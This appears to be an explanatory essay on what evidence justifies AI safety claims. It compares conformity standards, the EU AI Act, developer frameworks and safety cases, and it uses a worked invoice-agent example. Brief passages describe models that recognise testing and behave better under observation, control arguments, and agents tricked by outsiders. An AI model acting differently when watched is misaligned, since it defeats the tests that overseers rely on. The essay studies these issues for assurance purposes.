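# What counts as evidence that an AI system is safe: the expectations of regulators, certifiers and buyers

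## Safety claims, the evidence for them, and who has to be convinced

A safety claim about an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a statement that the system, in a given use, keeps a given risk below a given level. Developers make such claims when they train, release or sell their systems, and regulators, certifiers and purchasers have to decide what would justify believing them. For example, a company might claim that its AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks on its own with tools such as a browser or an email account, takes a harmful action in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks. The claim gives an exact number but leaves its other terms inexact, such as what counts as a harmful action.

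It is not clear which system a safety claim covers. An agent is a model together with its instructions, tools and permissions, and changing any of these can affect how often the agent does harm. A firm that builds on another company's model may not control changes to that model or even hear about them. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that suppliers can update a model without notice, so the version tested may not be the version now running.

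The use is also unspecified. An agent has many more chances to do damage when it has authority to pay invoices than when it only tidies calendars, so a buyer can infer little about one kind of work from a rate measured on another. The number of tasks matters as well. At a rate of exactly 1 in 10,000, an agent that handles a million tasks a day takes a hundred harmful actions a day.

The word "harmful" is also vague. Deleting a draft, paying a fraudster and breaking into another company's network would each count as one harmful action, though they differ in severity. It is unclear whether the company counts actions that an outsider tricked the agent into taking. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), a paper on the Chinese word for both safety and security, mentions a threat of this kind, which is first a security problem but also defeats the original safety claim.

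A rate of harmful actions per task also doesn't show how likely a disaster is. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gives a sample objective for frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability so far. Under that objective, the probability of an event that kills at least 1,000 people must be below 1 in 10 million per year. Suppose the agent performs a billion tasks a year. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, it takes 100,000 harmful actions, and no more than about one in a trillion of those could be a catastrophe of that size if the agent is to meet the objective. Tests on ordinary tasks could not establish a fraction that small, so the developer would need a separate argument about severity.

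The company has not said how confident it is in its number either. Statistics can determine how many trials the number would need, but trials help only if the test tasks resemble the real ones. For example, Tom's Hardware reported in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that on one of OpenAI's internal benchmarks for computer use, the share of misaligned outcomes fell from 18.8% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 3.4%, or 340 in 10,000, with its successor, GPT-6 Astra. A reader cannot tell whether that is better or worse than the agent's claimed rate without knowing how likely the benchmark tasks are to provoke misbehaviour.

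*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists what a bounded claim should identify, including the system and model versions, the distribution of tasks, the tools, the operating domain and the criteria for acceptable risk. A claim written along these lines might read: "Version 4.2 of the agent can enter supplier invoices and prepare payments in one accounting program. It alters a payment without a clerk's approval in fewer than 1 in 10,000 invoices of the kind the firm received last year (95% confidence), as long as the model, tools and permissions stay the same." The wording is clumsy, but an outsider could find out if the claim is false.

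### Claim, argument and evidence

Engineers distinguish a claim from the evidence for it and the argument that connects them. Lee and colleagues define a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of a particular object, evidence as an artefact that establishes facts people can trust, and an argument as the rule that leads from the evidence to the claim. For the invoice agent, the evidence might be a log of test invoices. The argument would have to include reasons to believe that those invoices resemble the buyer's and that the people who graded the log would have noticed an altered payment. A sceptic who doubts either point can accept the whole log as accurate and still reject the claim.

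Assurance is the work of giving someone else justified confidence in a claim. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) uses the word only for the grounds of that confidence. It also defines a claim more strictly, requiring it to limit both the value of a property and the uncertainty about that value. By that standard, "fewer than 1 in 10,000" is incomplete because it limits only the value.

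Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are applied. If the agent wrongly alters 1 in 10,000 payments and a clerk catches nine in ten of those errors, the residual rate is 1 in 100,000. Because some risk remains, somebody has to decide how much is tolerable. Nobody in the United Kingdom has done so for frontier AI. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists missing definitions of acceptable harm first among ten gaps in the country's safeguards. The committee wants the government to decide what is tolerable and to answer to Parliament for that decision.

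The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose the agent handles 500 test invoices without incident. That result is consistent with the claimed failure rate, but also with one many times higher. If the developer has the burden of proof, the agent stays off the market until there is more evidence, whereas if the regulator has it, the agent goes on sale.

### Test results, certificates, audit opinions and safety cases

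People often mistake one of these four for another, which causes a good deal of confusion about AI safety.

A test result is a record of what a system did on certain tasks under certain conditions, for example three altered payments in 40,000 test invoices. That observed rate is below 1 in 10,000, but the true rate could easily be above that threshold. Any claim that goes beyond the record, including one about next month's invoices, is an inference.

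A certificate is a certifying body's statement that a product or an organisation met a list of requirements when the body checked. The check is called conformity assessment, and in some schemes the maker may carry it out. The value of a certificate depends on what the requirements are. For example, ISO 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI. A certificate under it covers the developer's procedures, so a company could hold a valid one even if its agent alters one payment in a hundred.

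An audit opinion is an auditor's reasoned conclusion on whether a company's information is accurate, or whether its conduct meets a standard. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that every audit report should state its scope, level of assurance and the conditions under which its conclusion holds, because a finding about a fast-changing system can mislead within days or weeks. They also borrow the idea of an expectations gap from accounting, where the public tends to believe that an audit rules out fraud, although the auditor accepted a much narrower job. An auditor of the invoice agent might confirm that the company ran the tests it reported and counted the failures honestly, without judging whether a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 is good enough.

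A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It is one kind of assurance case, a broader category that also covers arguments about properties other than safety. Nuclear power and aviation have long used safety cases. Buhl and colleagues insist that a safety case concerns outcomes, so a developer that followed a design standard or used the best available tests must also explain why this makes the risk acceptable. A test result can therefore serve as evidence in a safety case, and an auditor can examine the case, but neither the test result nor the audit can replace the argument.

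### Regulators, certifiers and buyers

A regulator decides whether to permit a system, restrict it or fine its developer. It can err by letting a dangerous system through or holding back a useful one, and it can also mistime its rules. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's frontier AI law, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which regulating too early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting too long may leave the public exposed.

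How much evidence a regulator can obtain depends on its powers. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) explains that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents from the providers of general-purpose models, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. Lena objects that providers still decide for themselves what "safe" means, what makes an evaluation conclusive and when to stop testing, and that they do not have to disclose these as decisions. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute is a respected testing body, but it depends on developers' voluntary cooperation. The Commons committee wants a separate regulator. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, this regulator could require independent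 verification of safety claims, delay or prohibit a release, and suspend a service already in use.

The certifier has a narrower decision, which is whether to sign or refuse, and an auditor who issues an opinion is in much the same position. A certifier's business depends on its reputation, so it has most reason to fear signing off on a system that then fails in public. It therefore has a motive to keep its statements narrow enough to defend, which is one way that expectations gaps arise. But when the developer is the customer, refusing also risks losing business. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories, as CalMatters reported in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The expert panel whose proposals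 Governor Gavin Newsom released in November 2026 recommended that the state license auditors, revoke the licences of those that lack independence or expertise, and consider assigning evaluations itself instead of letting companies choose.

A buyer needs to know whether to purchase a system, on what contract terms, and who pays if something goes wrong. Brundage and colleagues observe that standards of care for deploying frontier AI are unsettled, so a court may later find a firm negligent even if it adopted the system in good faith. Buyers typically fear this, as well as the more ordinary risk of paying for a product that does not do the job. A buyer also needs a claim about the tasks it will use the system for, but the developer usually has figures for tasks the developer chose.

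Unlike the certifier, the buyer can change the risk. Tam, in *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, advises companies to review their contracts with AI developers for safety and reporting obligations, to consider restricting what an AI system may do, and to keep a means of suspending it. Evidence that would be far too weak to justify buying an agent with full control of an account may be enough for one that can prepare payments but not release them.

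### What developers publish

Most of what these audiences read comes from the developers, in three kinds of document.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards each level of capability requires. It applies to the organisation and all its frontier models. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR counted nine companies whose policies contained capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a developer promises further precautions. It counted eleven whose policies covered the security of model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a model.

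Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July, is a current example. It sets thresholds for help with known chemical and biological weapons, help with novel ones, misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research. Earlier versions committed the company to reducing the absolute risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. The current version separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company expects to meet some of the industry-wide recommendations regardless, but says that it cannot commit to following them unilaterally. A framework is thus a conditional promise about conduct, not evidence about any one system. Buhl and colleagues add that showing the promise was kept is not enough for a safety case, since the developer would also have to explain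 why a model below the threshold is safe enough.

A system card is a developer's report on the tests and safeguards for a released model. If the invoice agent came from a frontier developer, a reader would expect to find a figure like 1 in 10,000 in the system card.

A risk report is a periodic written assessment of the severe risks that a developer's models pose. Anthropic's policy provides for one every three to six months, covering the models it has released and some that it uses only internally. In each report, the company must combine the threats, test results and safeguards into an estimate of residual risk, and explain why the benefits justify that risk. If it argues that its models add little to the danger that other developers' models already pose, it must analyse its competitors too. In the first report, published in February 2026, Anthropic assessed the catastrophic risk from its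 systems in several categories. The second, in August, ran to 186 pages. According to a post about it on the blog ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", and disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests.

That last item is a warning about all such documents, because the developer had been mistaken about its own safeguards and an outside reader could hardly have found the mistake. In its commentary *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the AI governance research centre GovAI welcomes the reports as a gain in transparency but notes that they still rest largely on self-reporting. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, normally decide whether the assessment is adequate.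 Outside review is required when a report covers models past the research-automation threshold and leaves out information that matters to the conclusion, or when the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for it.

### Five views of adequate evidence

There are at least five views on what evidence of safety is enough. One is that a developer has done its part when its product or organisation meets a recognised standard that others agreed in advance. Supporters of safety cases want the developer to argue, for each system and each use, that the remaining risk is acceptable. Those who put measurement first would judge by the observed failure rate, with its uncertainty stated. Advocates of independent evaluation, such as Brundage and colleagues, would rely on the conclusion of an outside party with deep access to the system and the company. Under the disclosure-first approach, which Singer, Ziosi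 and colleagues find in California's law, developers publish their practices and the evidence behind them, officials verify what they can, and stricter rules are deferred until more is known.

These views overlap, and a regulator could adopt several at once. They differ first on who bears the burden of proof. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, wants the developer to prove that an advanced system is suitable for release. Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill that would do nearly the opposite when the government wants to block a release. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, reports that the government would have to ask a federal judge, and could succeed only if it foresaw near-term harm above $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured.

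They also disagree about whether tests can be trusted. Anthropic argued in a November 2026 paper that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not reveal how models behave in real situations, as Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, is a deeper worry, because a model that behaves better under observation could pass any number of trials. A figure such as "fewer than 1 in 10,000" may therefore describe only how the model behaves during tests.

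They also disagree about who should do the checking. The developer knows the most but also has the most to gain, while outsiders depend on access that the developer may control. Precedent divides them too. Brundage and colleagues expect early norms on access, evaluation and disclosure to act as "soft law" that shapes what later oversight can demand. A regulator that has accepted a risk of 1 in 10,000 from one company will find it awkward to require 1 in 100,000 from the next, and a buyer that has received a full safety case may not accept just a certificate next time.

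## The view that meeting an agreed standard is enough

People who think meeting an agreed standard is enough want AI safety to work much as kettle safety does. A committee of engineers decided years ago how a kettle should behave when it boils dry. Buyers trust that the manufacturer followed the committee's rules, so they do not ask it to argue that the kettle is safe.

Their best argument is that a standard makes products easier to check. Suppose 300 companies sell software that ranks job applicants. If each writes its own argument for the safety of its product, a regulator needs people who can find the weak step in 300 different arguments, and the regulator in the next country may have to repeat the work. With a standard, experts agree on the requirements once, in committee. An inspector of ordinary skill can then compare each product with those requirements, and a second inspector can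 repeat the comparison and catch the first one's mistakes.

A common rule also treats companies alike. When approval depends on persuasion, a large developer has an advantage over a firm of ten because it can hire people who persuade well. The European Commission gave a similar reason in a draft of its request for AI standards, where it hoped for equal conditions of competition, particularly for small and medium-sized firms. The Estonian standards body EVS stresses legal certainty. A company that knows the standard knows what it will have to show before it spends money on building anything.

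Another advantage of a standard is that a committee decides how much testing is enough before any particular product depends on the answer. A regulator who judges a finished product does so with a launch date approaching and investors waiting.

Supporters of this view argue that a regulator with a few dozen specialists will let through fewer dangerous systems by enforcing a decent standard than by weighing clever safety arguments. They need not believe that every conforming system is safe. Their claim may well be true, but it depends on having a decent standard. The European Union (EU) wrote its AI Act on the assumption that such standards would be available, and has been waiting for them in the years since.

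### The route through the EU AI Act

The conformity route in the Act applies to "high-risk" systems, which fall into two groups. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) describes the first as the uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment, credit scoring, education, biometrics, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. The second consists of AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, toys and lifts. To decide what belongs in this second group, the Commission considers what a fault could cause as well as what the software is for. According to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems*, software that tunes combustion in a household gas appliance counts as a safety component even if its maker describes it as an energy saver, because a fault could produce carbon monoxide. The applicant-ranking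 software falls into the first group. The invoice agent of the previous section would probably fall into neither, so its developer could sell it in Europe without any of the steps below.

The provider, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, must first meet the requirements in Articles 9 to 15. It has to manage risks throughout the system's life, train the system on relevant and representative data, write technical documentation, and build the system to keep logs. It must also give employers usable instructions and design the system so that a person can oversee and overrule it. The system must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 17 also requires a quality management system, which consists of written procedures for designing, testing, changing and monitoring the company's products.

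The legislators did not specify what level of accuracy is appropriate for ranking applicants. They left such detail to harmonised standards, which the European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then reviews the substance of each finished standard and, if it reflects the law accurately, submits it for reference in the EU's Official Journal.

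That reference gives the standard its legal effect. Under Article 40, authorities presume that a system built to the standard meets the requirements, but only as far as the standard covers them. This shifts part of the burden of proof from the provider to the authorities, who must produce evidence if they suspect a breach. A provider may comply in some other way, but it then has to show that its method is good enough.

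As a fallback, Article 41 lets the Commission write common specifications if the standards bodies decline a request, miss the deadline or deliver inadequate standards. These specifications create the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards. A provider that departs from them must justify its alternative as at least equivalent.

The system then undergoes a conformity assessment under Article 43 of the Act. For every use in Annex III except biometrics, the provider does this itself, with no outsider involved. It checks its quality system against Article 17, examines its documentation against the requirements, and confirms that it designed the product as the documents describe. For biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces at a distance, the provider may assess itself only if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications in full. Otherwise it needs a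 notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated to do such assessments. AI in a regulated product goes through the procedure in that product's own law, which involves a notified body for lifts and many medical devices, but not for many toys.

A provider that follows the standards is sometimes allowed to check its own compliance. But Mondaq reports that the Commission's draft guidelines rule out using harmonised standards and internal checks to take a product out of the high-risk category altogether, which some manufacturers had hoped to do.

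After a successful assessment, the provider signs a declaration of conformity, registers most Annex III systems in a database and applies the CE marking. If a notified body took part in production control, its identification number follows the marking. When an employer sees a CE marking without a number on applicant-ranking software, it means the provider assessed the software itself.

If the provider substantially modifies the system, the verdict lapses and the provider must repeat the assessment. The Act exempts changes to a system that keeps learning if the provider foresaw and documented them at the first assessment. It is less clear how these rules would apply to the unannounced model updates that Lee and colleagues describe.

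### The standards so far

The Commission first asked for AI standards in 2023. The two European bodies responsible, CEN and CENELEC, gave the task to a joint committee, JTC 21. By October 2025 the work was so late that they changed their procedure. Normally the national members comment on a draft at an enquiry stage and later hold a formal vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that a draft with a positive enquiry could skip the vote, and that the committee would deal with the comments in the next version. The bodies called this exceptional and temporary. They also planned for a smaller group to finish the most delayed drafts. According to the law firm CMS, several committee members warned that the changes could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences.

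The first result was EN 18286, on quality management systems. According to the tracker Digital Policy Alert, it was adopted on 12 July 2026 and took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as one part of a broader suite for organisations in any sector. The law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) notes that providers that implement the standard are now presumed to meet Article 17.

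Article 17 concerns the company, however, so the seller of the applicant-ranking software can now rely on a standard to show that it has proper testing procedures, but not that the software is accurate enough or resists attack. The standards on those points are at an earlier stage. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), draft prEN 18228, and its *prEN 18282*, on cybersecurity, both went to enquiry in May 2026. The catalogue lists January 2027 as the publication date for prEN 18282.

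The delay has already changed the law. The high-risk rules were to apply from August 2026 for the Annex III uses and from August 2027 for regulated products. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Its recitals, in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), state that late standards and late national arrangements made the compliance burden heavier than legislators had expected. Legal 500 points out that the new dates are fixed. If JTC 21 is late again, providers will have to meet the requirements without a standard to follow, and each will have to make its own argument that it complies, which the conformity route is meant to avoid.

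The new dates also affect systems already on sale. Software put on the market before the relevant date comes under the high-risk rules only if its design is significantly changed afterwards, though the rules are stricter for systems meant for public authorities. An employer could therefore still be using applicant-ranking software in 2029 that nobody, including its maker, has ever assessed.

Outsiders have complained about who agrees the standards. A complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, followed questions about the transparency rules that apply to CEN and CENELEC and the range of expertise in JTC 21. *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more openness in how these bodies develop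 AI standards. Openness matters because the case for conformity depends on a committee having settled the hard questions fairly, and outsiders cannot judge that if they do not know who sat on the committee or what its members disagreed about.

### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

Requirements written for applicant-ranking software or a gas boiler fit a general-purpose model badly, because such a model has no single use. The Act puts these models under separate obligations, which have applied since August 2025. No harmonised standard covers those obligations yet. Until one does, a provider can demonstrate compliance by signing the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission has endorsed, and keeping its commitments. A provider that does not sign must show the Commission by other adequate means that it complies. Signing does not bring the presumption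 of conformity that following a harmonised standard would, so the Commission can still check whether a signatory complies.

The Code's safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models, which the Act classes as carrying systemic risk. Its signatories write two main documents. The Safety and Security Framework sets out how the company identifies and analyses severe risks, what level of risk it will accept and what safeguards it will use. It must always cover four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; offensive hacking; and harmful manipulation. The Model Report applies the framework to one model. It describes the model, the evaluations and the safeguards, and explains why the company is going ahead, including why the remaining risk is acceptable, how large the safety margin is, and what conditions would invalidate the reasoning.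 OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is a single document meant to satisfy both the EU and California. It covers models that OpenAI has released and, for the risk that a model evades oversight, some that it uses only internally.

Under Commitment 8 of the Code, signatories must also document which parts of the company are responsible for four jobs. Some people own a risk and manage it day to day, others support and monitor them, a board or committee oversees the whole, and an assurance function such as internal audit checks that the arrangement works. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in October, adds a legal reading of the commitment, comparisons with other safety-critical industries and a detailed checklist. It also covers the staff, money, access to information and computing power these people need, and the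 company's duty to promote a healthy risk culture. An outsider could verify most of the checklist from an organisation chart and a budget, but the risk culture would be much harder to verify.

The Commission has been able to fine these providers since August 2026, in addition to the AI Office's powers to inspect them. These powers matter because the Model Report contains the provider's reasons for going ahead, and a checklist can establish that a provider gave reasons but not that they are good. The EU has therefore not really adopted the view that conformity is enough for the models that worry it most, since it has standardised the report's headings but left the arguments to the provider. A supporter of conformity can reply that the Code is a stopgap until a harmonised standard arrives, and the Act does treat it as one. But a standard for these models would still have to define an acceptable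 risk of, for example, help with a biological weapon, and no committee has yet agreed on that.

### OpenAI's proposal for global standards

OpenAI wants standards without the legal framework around them. In a post of 21 September 2026, *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, it called on the United States to lead other countries in developing common standards for frontier models. Its main concern was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems increasingly take over the work of developing their successors. OpenAI wrote that fully autonomous self-improvement is not happening today and that nobody should pursue it until it can be done safely.

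Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports OpenAI's hope that standards can create "shared definitions of high-quality evidence" and agreed baselines for the rigour of safeguards. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* that the work would run through the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, national industry bodies and the existing network of AI safety institutes. The standards might specify how to measure the share of a company's research that happens autonomously, which automated processes should trigger immediate human review, and how to classify and report incidents. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI* mentions common severity levels and reporting thresholds.

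A common scale for classifying incidents would be useful even if no government made it compulsory. If every developer used it, a buyer could at least compare two companies' rates of harmful actions.

OpenAI said the standards "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements". Governments would decide whether and how to bring them into their own law. A standard would define good evidence without requiring anyone to produce it before a release. The company compared its plan with aviation, where countries share technical standards and keep their national authority. The comparison is a little awkward for OpenAI, because aviation regulators use that authority to certify an airliner's design before it carries passengers. OpenAI's plan would leave governments free to do the same with AI, though the company did not ask them to.

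OpenAI moved closer to such a gate in a later post, *People must remain in control of the future*, by arguing that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going beyond successive thresholds of capability. It suggested setting the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text (lower is better), and making the first test whether people can still monitor the model. The company also acknowledged that interpreting such standards will always require some judgement. That is fair, but it weakens the promise of cheap and uniform checking, since a developer and a regulator may apply the same standard and still disagree about whether a model is monitorable.

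### Whether standards arrive too late

Critics say that standards lag behind the technology, and the European record supports them. Three years passed between the Commission's first request and the first published standard, which covers management procedures. The average time is even longer, at six years, and the Commission expects its proposed reforms to cut it to four, according to caleaeuropeana.ro's *Comisia Europeană propune modernizarea standardizării europene, piatră de temelie a pieței unice*. Even at four years, a committee that began work on chatbots when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 would have finished at the end of 2026, by which time developers were selling agents that act on their own.

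Defenders have some good replies. The reforms would let companies use intermediate results to support conformity before the full standard is finished, and would clarify when the Commission may adopt common specifications. Experts drafted the Code of Practice in under a year. A standard can also leave out anything that dates quickly. For instance, it can require a provider to test against the attacks known at the time of testing without listing them.

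The first two replies make standards faster to produce but weaken the agreement behind them. When CEN and CENELEC let a draft skip its final vote, they publish sooner, but the result is harder to present as the settled view of the people it binds, and much of the case for conformity depends on its being that. The third reply seems right to me for management procedures, and it probably explains why EN 18286 came first. But the more a committee confines itself to methods that will not become outdated, the less anyone can learn from its standard about a particular system.

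### Whether a good process shows a safe product

The more serious objection is that a company can follow every step of a standard and still sell a dangerous system. For the same reason, Buhl and colleagues do not accept meeting a design standard as sufficient.

The French company PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel it had declared. The implants carried the CE marking, and a notified body, TÜV Rheinland, had audited the company's quality system. French authorities took the implants off the market in 2010. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held, in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland*, that a notified body had no general duty to inspect the devices themselves or make unannounced visits, although it had to act on signs that something was wrong. Fraud can defeat other kinds of evidence too, but testing the gel could have exposed this one, and the auditor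 had examined procedures instead.

Defenders of the AI Act can answer that its requirements do apply to the product. Article 15 covers the system's accuracy and robustness, and the cybersecurity draft is meant to supply objective criteria for deciding whether a solution achieves its purpose. They can add that a company with good procedures is more likely to find its own mistakes. That is plausible, but it is more a reason to trust the company in general than to trust any particular number. The legislators also planned for failure by requiring providers to monitor their systems after sale and report serious incidents. Under Article 82, a national authority that finds a system dangerous must make the company act even if the system complies with every requirement.

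Article 82 is the strongest of these replies, but relying on it means conceding the objection. If a compliant system can still present an unacceptable risk, someone has to judge the risk separately from compliance. Before sale, the provider usually does this. Article 9 requires the provider to reduce the remaining risk to a level it judges acceptable, and for most high-risk systems no outsider has to read its reasons unless an authority asks for them.

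## The view that developers must argue a full safety case

Under the AI Act, a provider can accept a remaining risk without any outsider reading its reasons. Supporters of safety cases want the developer to write out those reasons for each system and each use, and submit them to someone who can reject them.

This view is most persuasive when the technology is new. A committee can only write rules against the failures it knows about, and the developer of a new system is usually the first to encounter others. The developer also has the designs, the test results and the staff who worried about them. If it is only required to follow rules, it has little reason to use that knowledge to look for faults in its own product. A legal duty to explain why the product is safe gives it a reason, because a developer without an explanation has to stop and find one. British offshore oil companies came under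 a duty of this kind after the 1988 Piper Alpha disaster, which killed 167 people.

### Piper Alpha and the duty to argue

Piper Alpha was an oil and gas platform in the North Sea. On 6 July 1988, the day shift removed a safety valve from a pump for maintenance and closed the opening with a metal cover that could not hold gas under pressure. The night shift did not know this, and when a second pump failed, they started the first one. Gas leaked past the cover and exploded. Pipelines from neighbouring platforms then fed the fire.

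Occidental, the operator, had a permit system meant to keep each shift informed of what the other had taken apart. Government inspectors had also visited the platform, most recently in June 1988. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, found the inspections too superficial to be much use as a test of safety. The rules of the time specified equipment in detail, so an operator could comply without working out how a fire might spread across its platform.

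Cullen's report, published in 1990, made 106 recommendations. The best known was that every operator should submit a safety case for each installation. The operator would have to show that it had identified and controlled the major hazards, that it managed safety adequately, and that the crew would have a refuge and a way off. Cullen saw the safety case primarily as a way for the company to assure itself that its operations were safe, and only secondarily as a way to demonstrate this to the regulator.

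The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations followed in 1992. By the end of 1995, an existing platform could operate only if the Health and Safety Executive had accepted its safety case. This moved the burden of proof to the operator. Operators could still cite standards as evidence, but they now had to explain why those standards were enough for their own installations.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal use of safety cases in Britain to the nuclear industry in 1965, before the oil industry adopted them. Both industries build things that change slowly. Oil companies at first had to resubmit their safety cases every three years, which was reasonable for a steel platform, but the company that sells the invoice agent may get a new model from its supplier several times a year.

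### A small case for the invoice agent

Suppose the seller of the invoice agent wants to persuade a firm to let the agent prepare payments for a clerk to approve. The seller's safety case might look like this, though all the figures are invented.

| Part of the case | Content |
|---|---|
| Top claim | In this firm, fewer than 1 in 100,000 invoices will lead to a payment that the agent wrongly altered leaving the account. |
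| Sub-claim 1 | The agent wrongly alters a payment in fewer than 1 in 10,000 invoices. |
| Sub-claim 2 | The clerk catches at least nine in ten of those alterations. |
| Sub-claim 3 | The agent cannot release a payment itself. |
| Argument | An altered payment leaves only if the clerk misses it, so the two rates multiply: 1/10,000 × 1/10 = 1/100,000. |
| Evidence | 40,000 test invoices with no altered payment; a trial in which the clerk caught 188 of 200 planted errors; the bank's record of the agent's permissions. |
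| Assumptions | Next year's invoices resemble last year's. The model, tools and permissions stay the same. |
| Defeater | A fraudster could send the agent new bank details that also look genuine to the clerk. |
| Answer to the defeater | The clerk telephones the supplier before approving any change of bank details. |

A defeater is a reason to doubt some part of the case. It may count against a claim directly, or it may show that the evidence is unreliable or that the argument does not follow. Engineers often draw the whole case as a tree, with the top claim at the root. Goal Structuring Notation is a common way to do this. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that about three quarters of British military aircraft with safety cases used it.

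A good reviewer would probably challenge the multiplication first. The clerk caught 188 errors that the seller had planted, but those may have been crude, such as an extra zero. The final rate depends on how many of the agent's own alterations the clerk would catch. If the agent tends to make plausible changes and the clerk misses six in ten of them, the limit on the final rate rises to 6 in 100,000, six times what the seller claimed. The top claim might therefore not follow even if all the evidence in the table is accurate.

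The reviewer would then ask how the seller chose the 40,000 test invoices. If none came from a fraudster, the test provides little evidence about fraud. The assumption that the model will not change is also weak unless the seller's contract with its supplier guarantees it or the seller repeats the tests after each update.

Omissions from the case are harder to notice. The agent might pay the same invoice twice or send one supplier's bank details to another, and the table covers neither. A reviewer who checks the case line by line will not find these omissions, because no line is wrong. Somebody has to list the hazards independently and compare that list with the case.

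The seller can answer these objections by collecting better evidence, narrowing the claim or changing the product. The telephone call in the last row is a change to the product. The seller added it because somebody wrote down a way the case could fail, and it makes the firm safer whatever the reviewer decides about the rest.

### Arguments for frontier models

The invoice case rests on failure rates and a human check. With frontier models, developers have to decide what to argue when the harm is a catastrophe that nobody has observed. *Safety Cases* (2024), an early and influential paper by Clymer, Gabrieli, Krueger and Larsen, describes four kinds of argument, roughly in the order a developer would need them as its models improved.

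An inability argument holds that the model could not cause a catastrophe even if it or its user tried. For instance, if the model fails at every step of planning a serious cyberattack, the developer does not have to show that it would refuse to help with one. This is the easiest of the four arguments to support with tests, but it no longer holds once the model gains the ability.

The developer can then make a control argument, that its safeguards would prevent the model from doing the damage it is capable of. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer relies on the model itself, claiming that it could cause a catastrophe but will behave as intended. This is much harder to support, because a model that behaves well only during tests can produce the same test results as a trustworthy one. The last kind of argument is deference, in which people rely on the judgment of AI advisers they have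 good reason to believe, and the advisers judge the system safe. Deference mostly moves the difficulty to the advisers, which would need their own safety case.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* contains a similar transition. Once a model reaches the "High" capability threshold, OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the associated risks before deploying it. At the "Critical" threshold, OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development, even if it does not plan to deploy the model. In Clymer's terms, the company can no longer rely on inability and has to argue from its safeguards.

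Later in 2024, Buhl and colleagues set out four parts of a frontier safety case: its scope, its safety objectives, the arguments and the evidence. They want developers to justify both deployment and development, in which they include designing, training and fine-tuning a model. Their proposal does not cover companies that build products on someone else's frontier model. The seller of the invoice agent might be such a company, and would then have to connect its own safety case to whatever its supplier was willing to share.

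By 2026 there were enough proposals for Lee and colleagues to review 112 studies and classify the parts of a safety case. They distinguish three types of claim (plain assertions, claims that hold within stated constraints, and claims about capability) and five types of argument. For the invoice agent, a developer could make a demonstrative argument from its test results, or a causal argument that its permissions make a certain failure impossible. A risk-based argument would be based on the likelihood and severity of harm, and a normative one on a rule or standard that the agent meets.

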